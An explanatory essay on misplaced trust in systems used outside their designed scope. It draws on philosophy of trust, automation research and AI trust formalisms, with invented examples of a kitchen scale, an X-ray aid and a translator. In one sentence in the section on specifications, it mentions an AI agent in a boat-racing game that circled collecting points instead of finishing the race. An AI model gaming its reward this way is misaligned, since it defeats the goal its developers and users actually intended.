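# Trusting a system outside the contexts it was designed for

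## What does it mean to trust a system in a particular context?

A person can trust a system in a situation it wasn't built to handle. For example, a driver might let a motorway assistant steer through a town centre, or a cook might weigh out medicine on a kitchen scale. The system may be a good one, and the person may have had years of good results with it, but the person is mistaken about what it is for. Engineers and psychologists who study automation have described parts of this error, as have philosophers who study trust between people, though their terms only partly overlap.

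*Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022), a Stanford honours thesis in philosophy, starts with a case about a human driver. An English friend of Kearns had just learned to drive in the United States, and because he now had a licence, Kearns began lending him a car to practise in, often alone. In San Francisco the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street and nearly hit oncoming traffic. He had earned his licence in a suburb near the university, which had not prepared him for driving in a city. Kearns still lends him the car for the neighbourhood, but goes along when he wants to practise in the city.

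Kearns was right to think the friend could drive, but had generalized a sound belief about suburban driving to all driving. Since the near-crash, Kearns has been able to name the limits of this trust, which covers driving in the suburbs but not in the city, in a torrential rainstorm or blindfolded. Kearns expects some of these limits to change as the friend gets better at one-way streets and unprotected left turns.

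### Trust and reliance

"I trusted him with the car" can describe a state of mind or the act of handing over the keys. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent, or trustee, may be a person or a piece of automation, and the one who trusts is the trustor. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot, following the advice or lending the car.

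Lee and See base the distinction between trust and reliance on a model of attitudes by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In the model, beliefs shape an attitude (here, trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour (here, reliance) if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice without a matching level of trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study, not yet peer reviewed, whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Researchers cannot simply infer trust from reliance.

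A mistake about a system's purpose enters the chain at the beginning, among the beliefs, and may never affect behaviour. Someone can wrongly believe for years that a device would cope with some situation, but come to no harm because the situation never arises.

### From two places to four

Philosophers describe trust as a relation and disagree about how many places it has. The shortest form has two places, as in "A trusts B", where you simply trust your neighbour. The three-place form adds a task, as when you trust your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Most philosophers treat the three-place form as the basic one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

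Philosophers who describe trust as a relation between three things disagree about what the third is. For Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" is the starting point for most of the modern debate, it is a valued possession. A trusts B *with* something, as parents trust a babysitter with a child. Kearns repeats Margaret Urban Walker's objection that we also trust our friends to be honest, and it is hard to name anything we hand over when we do. In the version that is now standard, the third thing is an action, so A trusts B *to do* X.

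Paul Faulkner disagrees with this approach. He takes the two-place form, "A trusts B", as basic, because an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. An infant's trust in its mother is very different from trust in a machine, but adults may trust a brand or a phone in a similarly general way. If they do, their trust isn't tied to particular tasks or contexts, so they have no limits to check a new situation against.

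Kearns adds a fourth place to the trust relation, so that A trusts B to do X in context C. A three-place relation either holds or does not hold for a given triple, such as me, you and driving my car. If I trust you to drive my car only in dry weather, neither is right. Or suppose I trust you to carry an ornate tea kettle into the dining room, and then my small cousins start racing around the room at knee height. I would be foolish to trust you as I did before, even though you are the same person, with the same goodwill towards me, performing the same action. The difference is in the context, which the triple leaves out.

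The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone include context in their definition of trust, which relates a trustor, a trustee, an act and its result, a goal of the trustor's that the result serves, and the context in which the trustee is to act. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) uses this definition to work out how a change of context should change trust. In its example, a military analyst needs a reading from a sensor with a history of failures. If technicians have just serviced the sensor, the analyst can judge it by its record. If the failures usually follow sandstorms and there has just been one, the record is a bad guide to this reading. If the sensor is in enemy territory, where someone may be feeding it false signals, the analyst cannot tell how far the record applies.

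Cerutti and colleagues express each judgement as three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Call the judgement from the sensor's record *T*, the analyst's confidence that the record applies in this context *C*, and the combined judgement *W*. They require that:

- if *C* = (1, 0, 0), full confidence, then *W* = *T*;
- if *C* = (0, 1, 0), full disbelief, then *W* = *C*;
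- if *C* = (0, 0, 1), complete uncertainty, then *W* = *C*;
- the belief in *W* never exceeds the belief in *T*.

They checked eleven existing ways of combining such judgements, found none that met all four conditions, and devised a new one. Under these conditions, trust can never exceed what a system's record supports, and a bad context can reduce it to nothing even when the record is excellent. The conditions are rules for a prudent analyst, not evidence that people reason this way.

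The analyst's context differs slightly from Kearns's. Kearns includes in C only facts about the trustor and the trustor's own beliefs about the trustee, the action, and how the trustee has done elsewhere. A fact that means nothing to the trustor cannot be part of C. This is reasonable for explaining why a person trusts, but awkward for explaining how trust goes wrong, because the trouble often comes from a condition the trustor never thought about. The sandstorm, for example, is present even if the analyst never hears of it. To explain a mistake about what a system can handle, context therefore has to mean the conditions of use that affect whether the system performs, such as the task, inputs, users, place and time.

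Kearns considers the objection that trust needs no fourth place for context, because a detailed enough description of the action, such as "driving my car in the city at night", already includes it. Kearns grants that this works for some descriptions, but doubts that there is a natural place to stop adding detail. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that "Brutus killed Caesar" can be expanded with a theatre, a knife and further details until it describes the history of the world. Kearns also argues that the trustor's beliefs can't be part of the trustee's action, since "He drives the car while I believe he is careful" doesn't describe a kind of driving. Even if these arguments fail, Kearns says, four places are still easier to work with.

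The point about beliefs answers the objection only for Kearns's own, inward kind of context. City streets and darkness can easily be included in the description of an action, so for them the objection still holds logically. But the practical reply is stronger than Kearns makes it sound, because a trustor can be right about the action and wrong about the conditions. Kearns was right that the friend could drive a car, and a notation that combined driving and San Francisco would hide which of the two beliefs was wrong.

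### Trust in a contract

What a person trusts a system to do can also be described as a contract. The term comes from philosophy, where *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust* (Tallant, 2017) uses "contractual trust" for the three-place kind, in which one person trusts another to do something. Tallant builds on Katherine Hawley, who proposed in 2014 that trusting a person with a task requires believing that they are committed to it and counting on them to keep that commitment. Hawley uses "commitment" very broadly, to include commitments that are implicit or trivial, or that come with a role without anyone having promised anything.

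One of her examples is a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. You may rely on the leftovers, but you have no complaint if one day there are none. If the two of you eat together regularly, and the colleague describes tomorrow's menu while you say how much you look forward to it, the situation begins to involve a commitment, and the colleague should apologize if the food doesn't appear.

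Tallant thinks Hawley ties trust too closely to reliance. In one example, Hilary knows an online shop will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but she buys a present from a local shop because she likes to support local business. She has not relied on the online shop, yet it would be odd to say she distrusts it. Tallant therefore lets trust include the belief that the other party *could* be relied on if needed. This brings the philosophical account closer to that of Lee and See, who also allow trust without reliance.

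Hawley's wording requires the trustor to *believe* that the other party has made a commitment, but does not require that belief to be true. So a person can still trust another party to meet a commitment it never made.

Computer scientists have applied the idea to AI. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) argues that all trust between a person and an AI model is trust that some contract will hold, whether or not anyone has stated it. A contract is any behaviour that the person expects the model to uphold, such as predicting correctly, protecting privacy or treating people of different races equally. A model is *trustworthy to a contract* if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model to that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy to the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

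On this account, a claim that a model is trustworthy is incomplete unless it names a contract. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but fully expects it to crash on long ones or on several high-resolution images. Describing his attitude to the program takes separate contracts rather than a single level of trust.

They make a similar point about correctness. A model that sorts cases into two classes and is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, can still be trusted in some cases if an explanation of its workings shows that its errors have a pattern. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. A loan officer who knows this has reason to trust the model for some applicants and not for others, even though its overall accuracy has not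 changed. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell where it will be right, which takes more than knowing its average accuracy.

Jacovi and colleagues treat the contract as conditioned on the context of use, rather than giving context a separate place in their account. Their reason is that a model trained to classify medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with features that were rare there, "even though the 'contract' appears the same". They leave context out of their formulas to keep them readable.

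Treating context as part of the contract is tidy but can hide a misunderstanding. A developer and a doctor might both say that a system "classifies medical samples", while the developer has a narrower contract in mind than the doctor does. Jacovi and colleagues tell developers to make their contracts explicit, since users may otherwise assume contracts that the developer never meant to uphold. To locate a mistake, though, it helps to separate context from the contract and ask in which contexts each party thinks the behaviour holds.

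### Four kinds of scope

Suppose a manufacturer builds a kitchen scale and tests it indoors, on a level worktop, with food weighing between 20 grams and 5 kilograms. Those conditions are the scale's *designed scope*, the contexts its developers built and tested it to handle. Its *stated scope* is what the manufacturer claims it can handle in the manual, packaging, advertising and terms of use. The manual gives the tested range, but the marketing department has put "accurate to the gram" on the box above a photograph of a pinch of saffron, which weighs much less than 20 grams. The stated scope can therefore be inconsistent, and it can differ from what the engineers tested.

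The owner has weighed flour on the scale for years and thinks it will weigh anything that fits on top. That is her *believed scope*, and it includes a 6-kilogram parcel and 2 grams of powdered medicine. The scale's *working range* is what it actually weighs well enough, regardless of what anyone intended, wrote or thought. In this example, it weighs the parcel correctly but not the medicine.

A *scope mismatch* is a believed scope that includes contexts outside the designed scope. The owner has one with both the parcel and the medicine, but only the medicine will hurt her. She is lucky with the parcel because the working range extends beyond what was tested.

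Lee and See use the term purpose for something close to designed scope, the degree to which people use automation as its designers intended. They write that whether purpose guides an operator's trust often depends on whether anyone has told the operator what the designers intended. Even when someone has, people may understand it differently. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, observe that we may trust a medical decision-support system for medical advice but not for legal advice, and that what belongs to a person's "trust-contract" varies with that person's beliefs and priorities. Believed scope therefore depends on the user and can differ between owners of the same scale.

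The terms fit Kearns's friend reasonably well, although he is a person and not a designed system. He had learned to drive and got his licence in the suburbs. The licence was also valid in San Francisco, much as the saffron was on the box, and Kearns took it as evidence that his friend could drive there.

### Trust or mere reliance?

Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" here unless the trustee is a person. Hawley says that we rely on a shelf to hold our books but would not feel betrayed if it fell, and Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Everett and colleagues describe the current form of this view, in which AI lacks the motives and mental states that real trust requires, so "trusting" it is at best a loose term for relying on it. Kearns disagrees, and follows C. Thi Nguyen in treating trust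 as an attitude of not questioning, which a climber can have towards a rope. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word for AI because people attribute intentions to it. Duenser and Douglas offer a compromise in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Everett and colleagues also cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people think of AI, but it leaves open whether they are right. The mistake about scope arises on either view, because reliance also rests on some idea of what a thing can do. A person who merely relies on a shelf can be wrong about how many books it will hold, and the owner of the kitchen scale will get the wrong dose whether she trusts the scale or merely relies on it.

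## How does a mistaken belief about scope differ from other misplaced trust?

The owner of the kitchen scale might measure a wrong dose because she believes the scale can weigh 2 grams. She might also know that it can't but be in a hurry, or she might misread a better scale. No one could tell from the dose alone what she believed. Automation researchers have terms for failures like these, but most describe what people do with a system, whereas a mistake about scope is a false belief about what the system can do.

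### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The best-known terms come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* means an operator chooses to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform with it.

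Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a ship's fire detector never misses a fire but gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and a fire breaks out on one day in 10,000 (these figures are invented). The crew will hear about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and may well switch the detector off.

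Lee and See define misuse a little differently, as failures that occur when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and so rely on automation inappropriately. This is closer to a mistake about scope, because a system's designed scope is largely a set of assumptions about where people will use it. The definition also covers only inadvertent violations. Someone who knows that a kitchen scale is unreliable below 20 grams, and weighs medicine on it because nothing else is at hand, is knowingly taking a risk, not acting on a false belief about the scale.

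Misuse covers much more than mistakes about scope. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies three causes of misuse and disuse, including that operators don't realize they can choose between automatic and manual control, and that they misjudge how useful each would be. A mistake about scope is a misjudgement of usefulness, but an operator who never noticed the manual option may have no view about scope.

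Lee and See's examples of failed partnerships include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. On that brief account, the crew relied on the system too much but understood its purpose, since they were using it to navigate.

People can also rely on a system outside its designed scope even when they understand that scope correctly. For example, a manager might order staff on a children's ward to use a system that its developers tested only on adults, and a nurse might object but comply. People can also believe a system's scope is narrower than it is, which will likely lead to disuse, as when a doctor refuses to use a system on elderly patients although its developers tested it thoroughly on them.

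### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See also compare a person's trust with what the automation can do. *Calibration* is how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls below it distrust. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system's capability ranges from poor to excellent and a person's trust hardly changes, resolution is low.

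*Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular parts of a system or follows changes in the situation. With high functional specificity, a pilot trusts each mode of an autopilot according to how well that mode works. With high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust follows the autopilot's capability from moment to moment. The term "temporal" is slightly misleading because Lee and See also apply it to the adjustments people should make when the context changes, which often have little to do with time.

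Researchers use these terms in different ways. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust. Even "calibration" has had two meanings since the 1990s. One early study defined it as the relation between how much people rely on a system and how reliable that system is, so it describes behaviour, whereas Lee and See use it to describe an attitude.

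A mistake about scope is mainly a failure of specificity, as an invented example shows. A hospital has an aid that reads X-rays, which its developers built and tested only on adults. It reads 95% of adults' X-rays correctly, but only 70% of children's. A clinician who has used the aid on adults for years knows from experience that it is right 95% of the time, and she expects the same for everyone. This year she gives it 1,000 images, 100 of them of children.

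| | Adults (900 images) | Children (100 images) | All (1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the aid makes | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Errors she expects, assuming 95% accuracy for everyone | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Errors she would expect, assuming 92.5% accuracy for everyone | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |

Her trust is exactly right for adults, who account for nine images in ten, but 25 percentage points too high for children, where she expects 5 errors and gets 30. Over all the images she expects 50 errors and gets 75, so the aid's overall accuracy is 92.5%, only 2.5 points lower than she assumed. Anyone who compared her trust with that average would conclude only that she trusts the aid slightly too much.

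Telling her the average would not solve the problem. If she applied 92.5% to everyone, she would expect the correct total of 75 errors, and her calibration would be perfect by an overall measure. But she would now trust the aid too little with adults and still far too much with children. The average also depends on the mix of patients. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were of children, overall accuracy would be 94.75%, and she would have little reason to suspect anything. If she took the aid to a children's hospital, she would expect 50 errors in 1,000 images and get 300.

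The clinician's trust stays the same while the aid's capability falls by 25 points, which also looks like poor resolution. But she might be very good at telling a 95% system from a 70% one, and if someone told her the figure for children, she would lower her trust by the right amount. It hasn't occurred to her that the patient's age makes a difference. A researcher who had only her trust ratings for each image might not be able to tell low resolution from low specificity, and would have to ask her.

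Failures of specificity and mistakes about scope overlap only partly. If the developers had tested the aid on children and published the 70% figure, a clinician who had heard only "95%" would be surprised by the same number of errors, but she would be mistaken about performance inside the designed scope. Trust can also be specific but have its boundary in the wrong place. A clinician might refuse to use the aid on young children but use it on 16-year-olds because she counts them as adults, even though the developers tested nobody under 21.

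### When good results in one context produce trust in another

The clinician trusts the aid with children because it has done well with adults. Jacovi and colleagues judge trust by its cause, calling it *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it and *unwarranted* otherwise. In their example, a company with a large budget produces an accurate model and gives it an attractive interface. The interface accompanies the accuracy but doesn't cause it. If a user trusts the model because of its interface, her trust is unwarranted, since it would stay the same if the model's predictions got worse.

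This suggests an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much a person trusts the system.
2. Change how trustworthy the system really is, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the person's trust again.

The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Whether the clinician's trust looks warranted depends on what the experimenter changes. If the experimenter makes the aid worse at everything, the clinician sees it miss fractures in adults and trusts it less with all her patients, including children, so her trust looks warranted. If the experimenter makes it worse only on children, lowering its accuracy with them from 70% to 50%, and she seldom learns how their cases turn out, she will go on judging the aid by its record with adults. Her trust then stays the same and looks unwarranted.

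The formal definition does not make clear which experiment counts. Jacovi and colleagues require only that it be theoretically possible to change the person's trust by changing the system's ability to keep a contract. Making the aid worse at everything reduces both its ability to read children's X-rays and her trust, so on a literal reading her trust passes the test. But they also treat every contract as conditional on context, which suggests a stricter test, in which the experimenter changes performance in one context and holds it steady everywhere else. Her trust in the aid for children fails that test.

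Jacovi and colleagues' remarks on track records support the stricter reading. They argue that when a system earns trust through its past behaviour, like a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, the trust is really in the evaluation. The cases in the evaluation therefore have to match those in which the person will need to trust the system. An evaluation on nine hundred adults, for example, may be a poor guide to how well a system will diagnose a child.

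The stricter test may be too strict, because good results in one context can be evidence about another. An aid that reliably finds steel pins in adult bones will probably find them in children's bones, since steel looks much the same in both. A clinician who trusts the aid for this reason has a better case than one who never thought about age. But the test can't distinguish between them, because neither clinician's trust would change if an experimenter secretly made the aid worse at finding pins in children. To distinguish between them, we have to ask whether each had a reason to think the two contexts were alike.

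People can't respond to a change they can't see, so an experimenter who finds that trust stayed the same must check whether the participants had a fair chance to notice that the system had got worse. Jacovi and colleagues call this area of research underdeveloped. They cite one experiment in which even data scientists, who had some mathematical understanding of the models, developed unwarranted trust.

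### The lucky case and the reasons for trust

Suppose instead that the aid is right about 95% of children as well, although the developers never tried it on any. The clinician's believed scope still goes beyond the designed scope, but she gets no more errors than she expects. Her trust doesn't need to be more specific, because the aid is equally capable with both groups. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this case, in which a trustworthy model receives unwarranted trust and that trust is not betrayed.

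In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Georg Starke and Marcello Ienca argue that misplaced trust can lead to harm even when the system gives good advice. They imagine a patient who follows a sound AI system's advice about medication merely because the system is convenient to use. He gets a suitable drug, but a person who trusts without examining the grounds for it is likely to extend the same trust to systems that don't deserve it, and some of those will hurt him. In the X-ray example, an update could also stop the aid from working on children, and the developers may not find out because they will be checking that it still works on adults.

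A more careful clinician might run the aid on several hundred children's X-rays whose correct readings she already knows, find that it does well, and then start using it on children. Her believed scope also goes beyond the designed scope, so by definition she has a scope mismatch. But she isn't mistaken, because she knows what the developers tested and bases her trust on results from children. If the aid became less accurate on children, more checks of the same kind would show it. A scope mismatch is therefore not enough to establish an error. It also matters whether the person's grounds for the belief apply to the context in question.

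Starke and Ienca's patient belongs to a classification with eight categories. A person either trusts or distrusts a system, the system either deserves trust or doesn't, and the person's reasons are either good or bad. The only satisfactory categories are trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, both for good reasons. They conclude that there are more ways to misplace trust and distrust than to place them well, which is true of the categories but doesn't show how often people fall into each.

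The X-ray aid needs a separate entry in the classification for each context, because it deserves trust with adults but not, in the original example, with children. The clinician's trust in the aid for children then resembles another of Starke and Ienca's cases, in which an unsound system happens to give a patient a recommendation that agrees with medical guidelines, and the patient decides to trust the system because of it. In both cases, someone draws too broad a conclusion from a true observation. The clinician's mistake is probably harder to spot, because she has much more evidence than the patient, namely years of correct results.

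Starke and Ienca also describe a patient who gets scope right. The patient, from an ethnic minority, distrusts an AI system's diagnosis because they know its developers trained it only on data from other populations. Starke and Ienca count official approval, for instance by the US Food and Drug Administration, among the good reasons for trust. Approval has the same weakness as the driving licence of Kearns's friend, since it is good evidence only for the kinds of use the regulator examined.

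### Errors that can look the same

A clinician who understands an aid's scope can still overestimate its reliability within that scope. If she knows the aid is for adults only but thinks it is right about 99% of them, she will expect 9 errors among 900 adults and get 45. Learning the correct figure for adults will correct her mistake, but it will not help the clinician in the original example, who already has that figure right.

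A user may hold correct beliefs about a system and still stop checking its output, which researchers often call complacency. Parasuraman and Riley list factors that affect how well people monitor automation, including their workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how noticeable its status indicators are. Complacency does not require a false belief about what the system is for. At the end of a long shift, a clinician may accept an aid's reading of a child's X-ray without checking it, even though she knows the developers tested the aid only on adults.

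Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. For example, a clinician who sees what looks like a fracture might write "no fracture" because the aid reports none. Mehrotra and colleagues describe early studies in which people followed computer advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant, and note that researchers called this either automation bias or complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

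Attention is less central to a mistake about scope. A clinician can study everything on the aid's screen and still not learn that all the training images were of adults. Looking harder at the X-ray itself would help her catch the aid's error, but it would also help if she had overestimated the aid's reliability or fallen into automation bias, so catching the error doesn't show which problem she had.

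One problem can also lead to another. Mehrotra and colleagues report that the researchers Knee and Schryver suggested misplaced trust comes partly from machines performing consistently on tasks their operators don't fully understand. Years of good results with adults could make the clinician both less watchful and more willing to use the aid on children.

Deception is different again, because it concerns how a person came to hold a belief. If a salesman knows that the developers tested the aid only on adults but tells the clinician that it works at any age, she has both been deceived and formed a mistaken belief about scope. If he had instead lied about its accuracy with adults, she would have overestimated its reliability within scope. The distinction affects who is to blame, since a clinician who believed a plausible lie may have acted reasonably.

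### Is "overtrust" an explanation or a label?

All of this assumes that researchers can find out what operators believe and how much they trust a system. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized how their field uses such ideas. Their main example was complacency caused by automation, which they called a folk model. They argued that folk models relabel a large concept instead of breaking it into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that no observation could refute such models, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to explain. They advised focusing less on uncertain inferences about states of mind and more on the characteristics of human performance.

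The objection is especially troubling for explanations of accidents. Lee and See begin their review with the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots, they write, trusted the autopilot's ability and so failed to take manual control. The pilots may have trusted it, but if the only evidence is that they didn't take control, saying they trusted it too much only repeats that fact. They might instead have been distracted, or confused about what the aircraft was doing.

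Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, an operator's grasp of what is going on). Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish each from performance. They also rejected the charge that claims about these concepts cannot be refuted.

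A result that Lee and See report supports them on that last point. In an experiment published in 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire that measures people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. The obvious prediction, that people with high scores would miss more failures, could therefore be tested and was wrong. But the same result also makes it harder to explain a missed failure by the operator's general tendency towards complacency.

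De Winter and Eisma took up the 2004 critique again in 2024, and *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) answered that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had "thoroughly debunked" it. That is too strong where accidents are concerned. The 2008 reply makes a good case that researchers can measure trust if they plan to do so before anything goes wrong, but crash investigators rarely have such a measurement. Trust can be real and measurable even if an accident alone is no evidence that there was too much of it.

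A claim about scope is easier to refute than a claim about complacency because it is about a specific belief, that the system could handle a particular context. If the clinician told a colleague the day before that the aid was for adults only, the claim is almost certainly false. But an investigator can make this claim circular too, by reasoning that the clinician must have thought the aid worked on children because she used it on a child.

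### Evidence of what the person believed

To avoid circular reasoning, an investigator needs evidence of what the clinician believed that is independent of the failure. Records from before the failure are the most useful. She may have answered a question about children in a training course, asked the supplier about age limits, or written instructions for colleagues on the children's ward. What she says afterwards is weaker evidence, because she knows how the case ended and may benefit from claiming she was misled.

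Her past behaviour can help show what she believed, if it covers both adults and children. If she double-checked one adult X-ray in ten but every child's, she suspected a limit. If she double-checked one in ten of each, she probably saw no difference between them, although she may have seen one and had no time to act on it. If she had stopped checking altogether, a general lapse in monitoring is more likely. A single act of reliance is much weaker evidence of what she believed. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

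The investigator also has to establish the designed scope from the developers' test records. If they did test the aid on children, the clinician was wrong about its reliability, not its scope. Finally, the investigator should have some reason to think that the belief affected her decision. If her manager had ordered her to use the aid on every patient, she would have used it on the child whatever she believed. But if she had stopped using it on patients with metal implants as soon as she learned of a problem with them, she would probably have stopped using it on children too, had anyone told her it wasn't designed for them. Without such evidence, the investigator can report that she relied on the aid outside its designed scope, but not why.

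## Who decides what a system is for when its specification is vague?

An investigator who wants to know whether developers designed an X-ray aid for children can look up what they tested, but the records may not settle the question. Suppose the test plan mentions "patients aged 2 to 90" but the test images include only four children, while the brochure describes an aid "for every patient". The developers, the hospital and the clinician could each explain differently what the aid is for, and each could cite a document in support.

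### Why specifications have gaps

A specification is a detailed description of a system that engineers use to build it or to check that it works. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) draws on a workshop of British researchers to explain why specifications are hard to write for systems that act with little human supervision, such as driverless cars and drones.

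Part of the difficulty is that rules are written in ordinary language. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can, but without cutting in. The rule gives no distance. Learner drivers find out roughly what it means in lessons, and examiners check that they all understand it in much the same way, but an engineer who programs a car to follow the rule has to choose an exact distance.

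Other gaps come from facts so obvious that nobody writes them down. In one of Abeywickrama and colleagues' examples, an engineer specifies that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall, then uses software to try to generate a control program that meets the specification. The software reports that no such program exists, because the specification allows for walls that move and hit the robot. The result changes once the engineer adds that walls stay still, which a human warehouse worker would never need to be told.

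Engineers can't close every gap in a specification by adding detail. When researchers checked the specification of an infusion pump, which delivers fluids into a patient's body, an omission caused a false alarm that they could remove only by making the specification much more complex. For some tasks, nobody knows what detail to add. Radiologists have never fully written down how they read images, so developers may specify an AI aid only by how well it agrees with radiologists. The specification then depends on which images the developers choose. If all the images are of adults, the specification omits children even though nobody decided to leave them out.

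Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe an ideal contract that sets out what should happen in every possible situation, and explain why people can hardly ever write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete. But neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several reasons for such gaps:

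- The people drafting the contract don't think of every situation.
- Working out and writing down more terms would cost too much.
- A court could not check whether some situation had occurred, or only at great expense.
- The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to fill the gap if they fall out.
- One party gains from the gap, for example because mentioning a problem would reduce what the contract is worth to it.

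Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write about the reward function, the formula that developers use to score an AI agent's behaviour. When OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, the agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the last reason on the list applies less obviously to AI, since designers don't bargain with a machine. But it easily applies to sellers and buyers. For example, a company that knows its X-ray aid does badly on children may prefer to leave age out of its brochure.

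People manage with incomplete contracts because culture and law supply implied terms. Farmers and their customers have a good idea of what happens to an order of peas after a hurricane, and a judge can decide if they disagree. Buyers of a new kind of software may have few customs to go by, and a court may not consider their case for years, if ever.

### Four ways to fill a gap

Imagine a hand-held translator labelled "Translates everyday conversations in 40 languages". The developers made it for tourists and tested it in shops, restaurants and hotels. They meant it to work in all 40 languages but had hardly any recordings of Lao, and it gets one Lao sentence in three wrong. It is nearly always right in Spanish, even about medicine, which the developers never tested.

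We can decide whether the translator is "for" a particular conversation in at least four ways: by what its designers intended, what its written description covers, what a reasonable buyer would infer from that description, or what the translator does well. The answers differ from one conversation to the next.

| Conversation | Designers' intent | Words on the box | Reasonable buyer's inference | Actual performance |
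|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering dinner in Spanish | Included | Included | Included | Good |
| Ordering dinner in Lao | Included | Included | Included | Poor |
| Asking a pharmacist in Spanish about a child's dose | Not included | Unclear | Probably included | Good |
| Taking a patient's medical history in Lao | Not included | Unclear | Depends on the buyer | Poor |

The designers' intent explains why they built the translator as they did, but buyers can't see it. Even engineers may struggle to recover it later, and Abeywickrama and colleagues list establishing the real intent behind a requirement among the problems for regulators. Intent can also be wider than the designed scope. The developers intended the translator for Lao but hardly tested it in that language.

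Anyone can read the description on the translator's box, and it stays the same after something goes wrong, but the word "everyday" doesn't settle whether a visit to the pharmacist counts. Sellers also tend to make more than one statement about a product. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) argues that AI companies market their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for their failures. If a leaflet in the translator's box rules out medical use, and an advertisement shows a father using the translator with a pharmacist, the seller's statements contradict each other.

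What a reasonable buyer would infer can fill gaps in a vague specification. Tourists' children fall ill, so a buyer could reasonably expect a translator for everyday conversation to work at a pharmacy. A person's believed scope may be unreasonable, as when a man expects the translator to work on his dog. The difficulty is deciding which buyer to treat as the reasonable one, since taking a medical history is an everyday conversation for a nurse but not for a tourist.

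The translator's performance determines whether anyone comes to harm, but it can't determine what the translator is for. To say that a system has failed, we need some idea of what it should do that doesn't depend on how it performs. If the translator's purpose were whatever it did well, it could never fail. A tourist who used it to ask for rice in Lao and got liver would have no grounds for complaint, because ordering food in Lao would fall outside its purpose.

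The answer that matters therefore depends on why someone is asking. A parent deciding whether to rely on the translator at the pharmacy most needs to know how well it performs there. An engineer looking for a defect needs to know what the team intended. A judge deciding whether the seller misled the parent will care about the words on the box and how an ordinary buyer would read them.

### Can a contract be unspoken?

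Jacovi and colleagues seem inconsistent about unstated contracts. They allow a person's trust to rest on one, but also say that "the contract must be explicit" if we are to discuss trust between people and AI.

The two statements are compatible if they concern different people. A parent can trust the translator to get a dose right without putting this into words. But a researcher studying that trust has to write down what the parent trusts the translator to do, or nobody could check whether it did.

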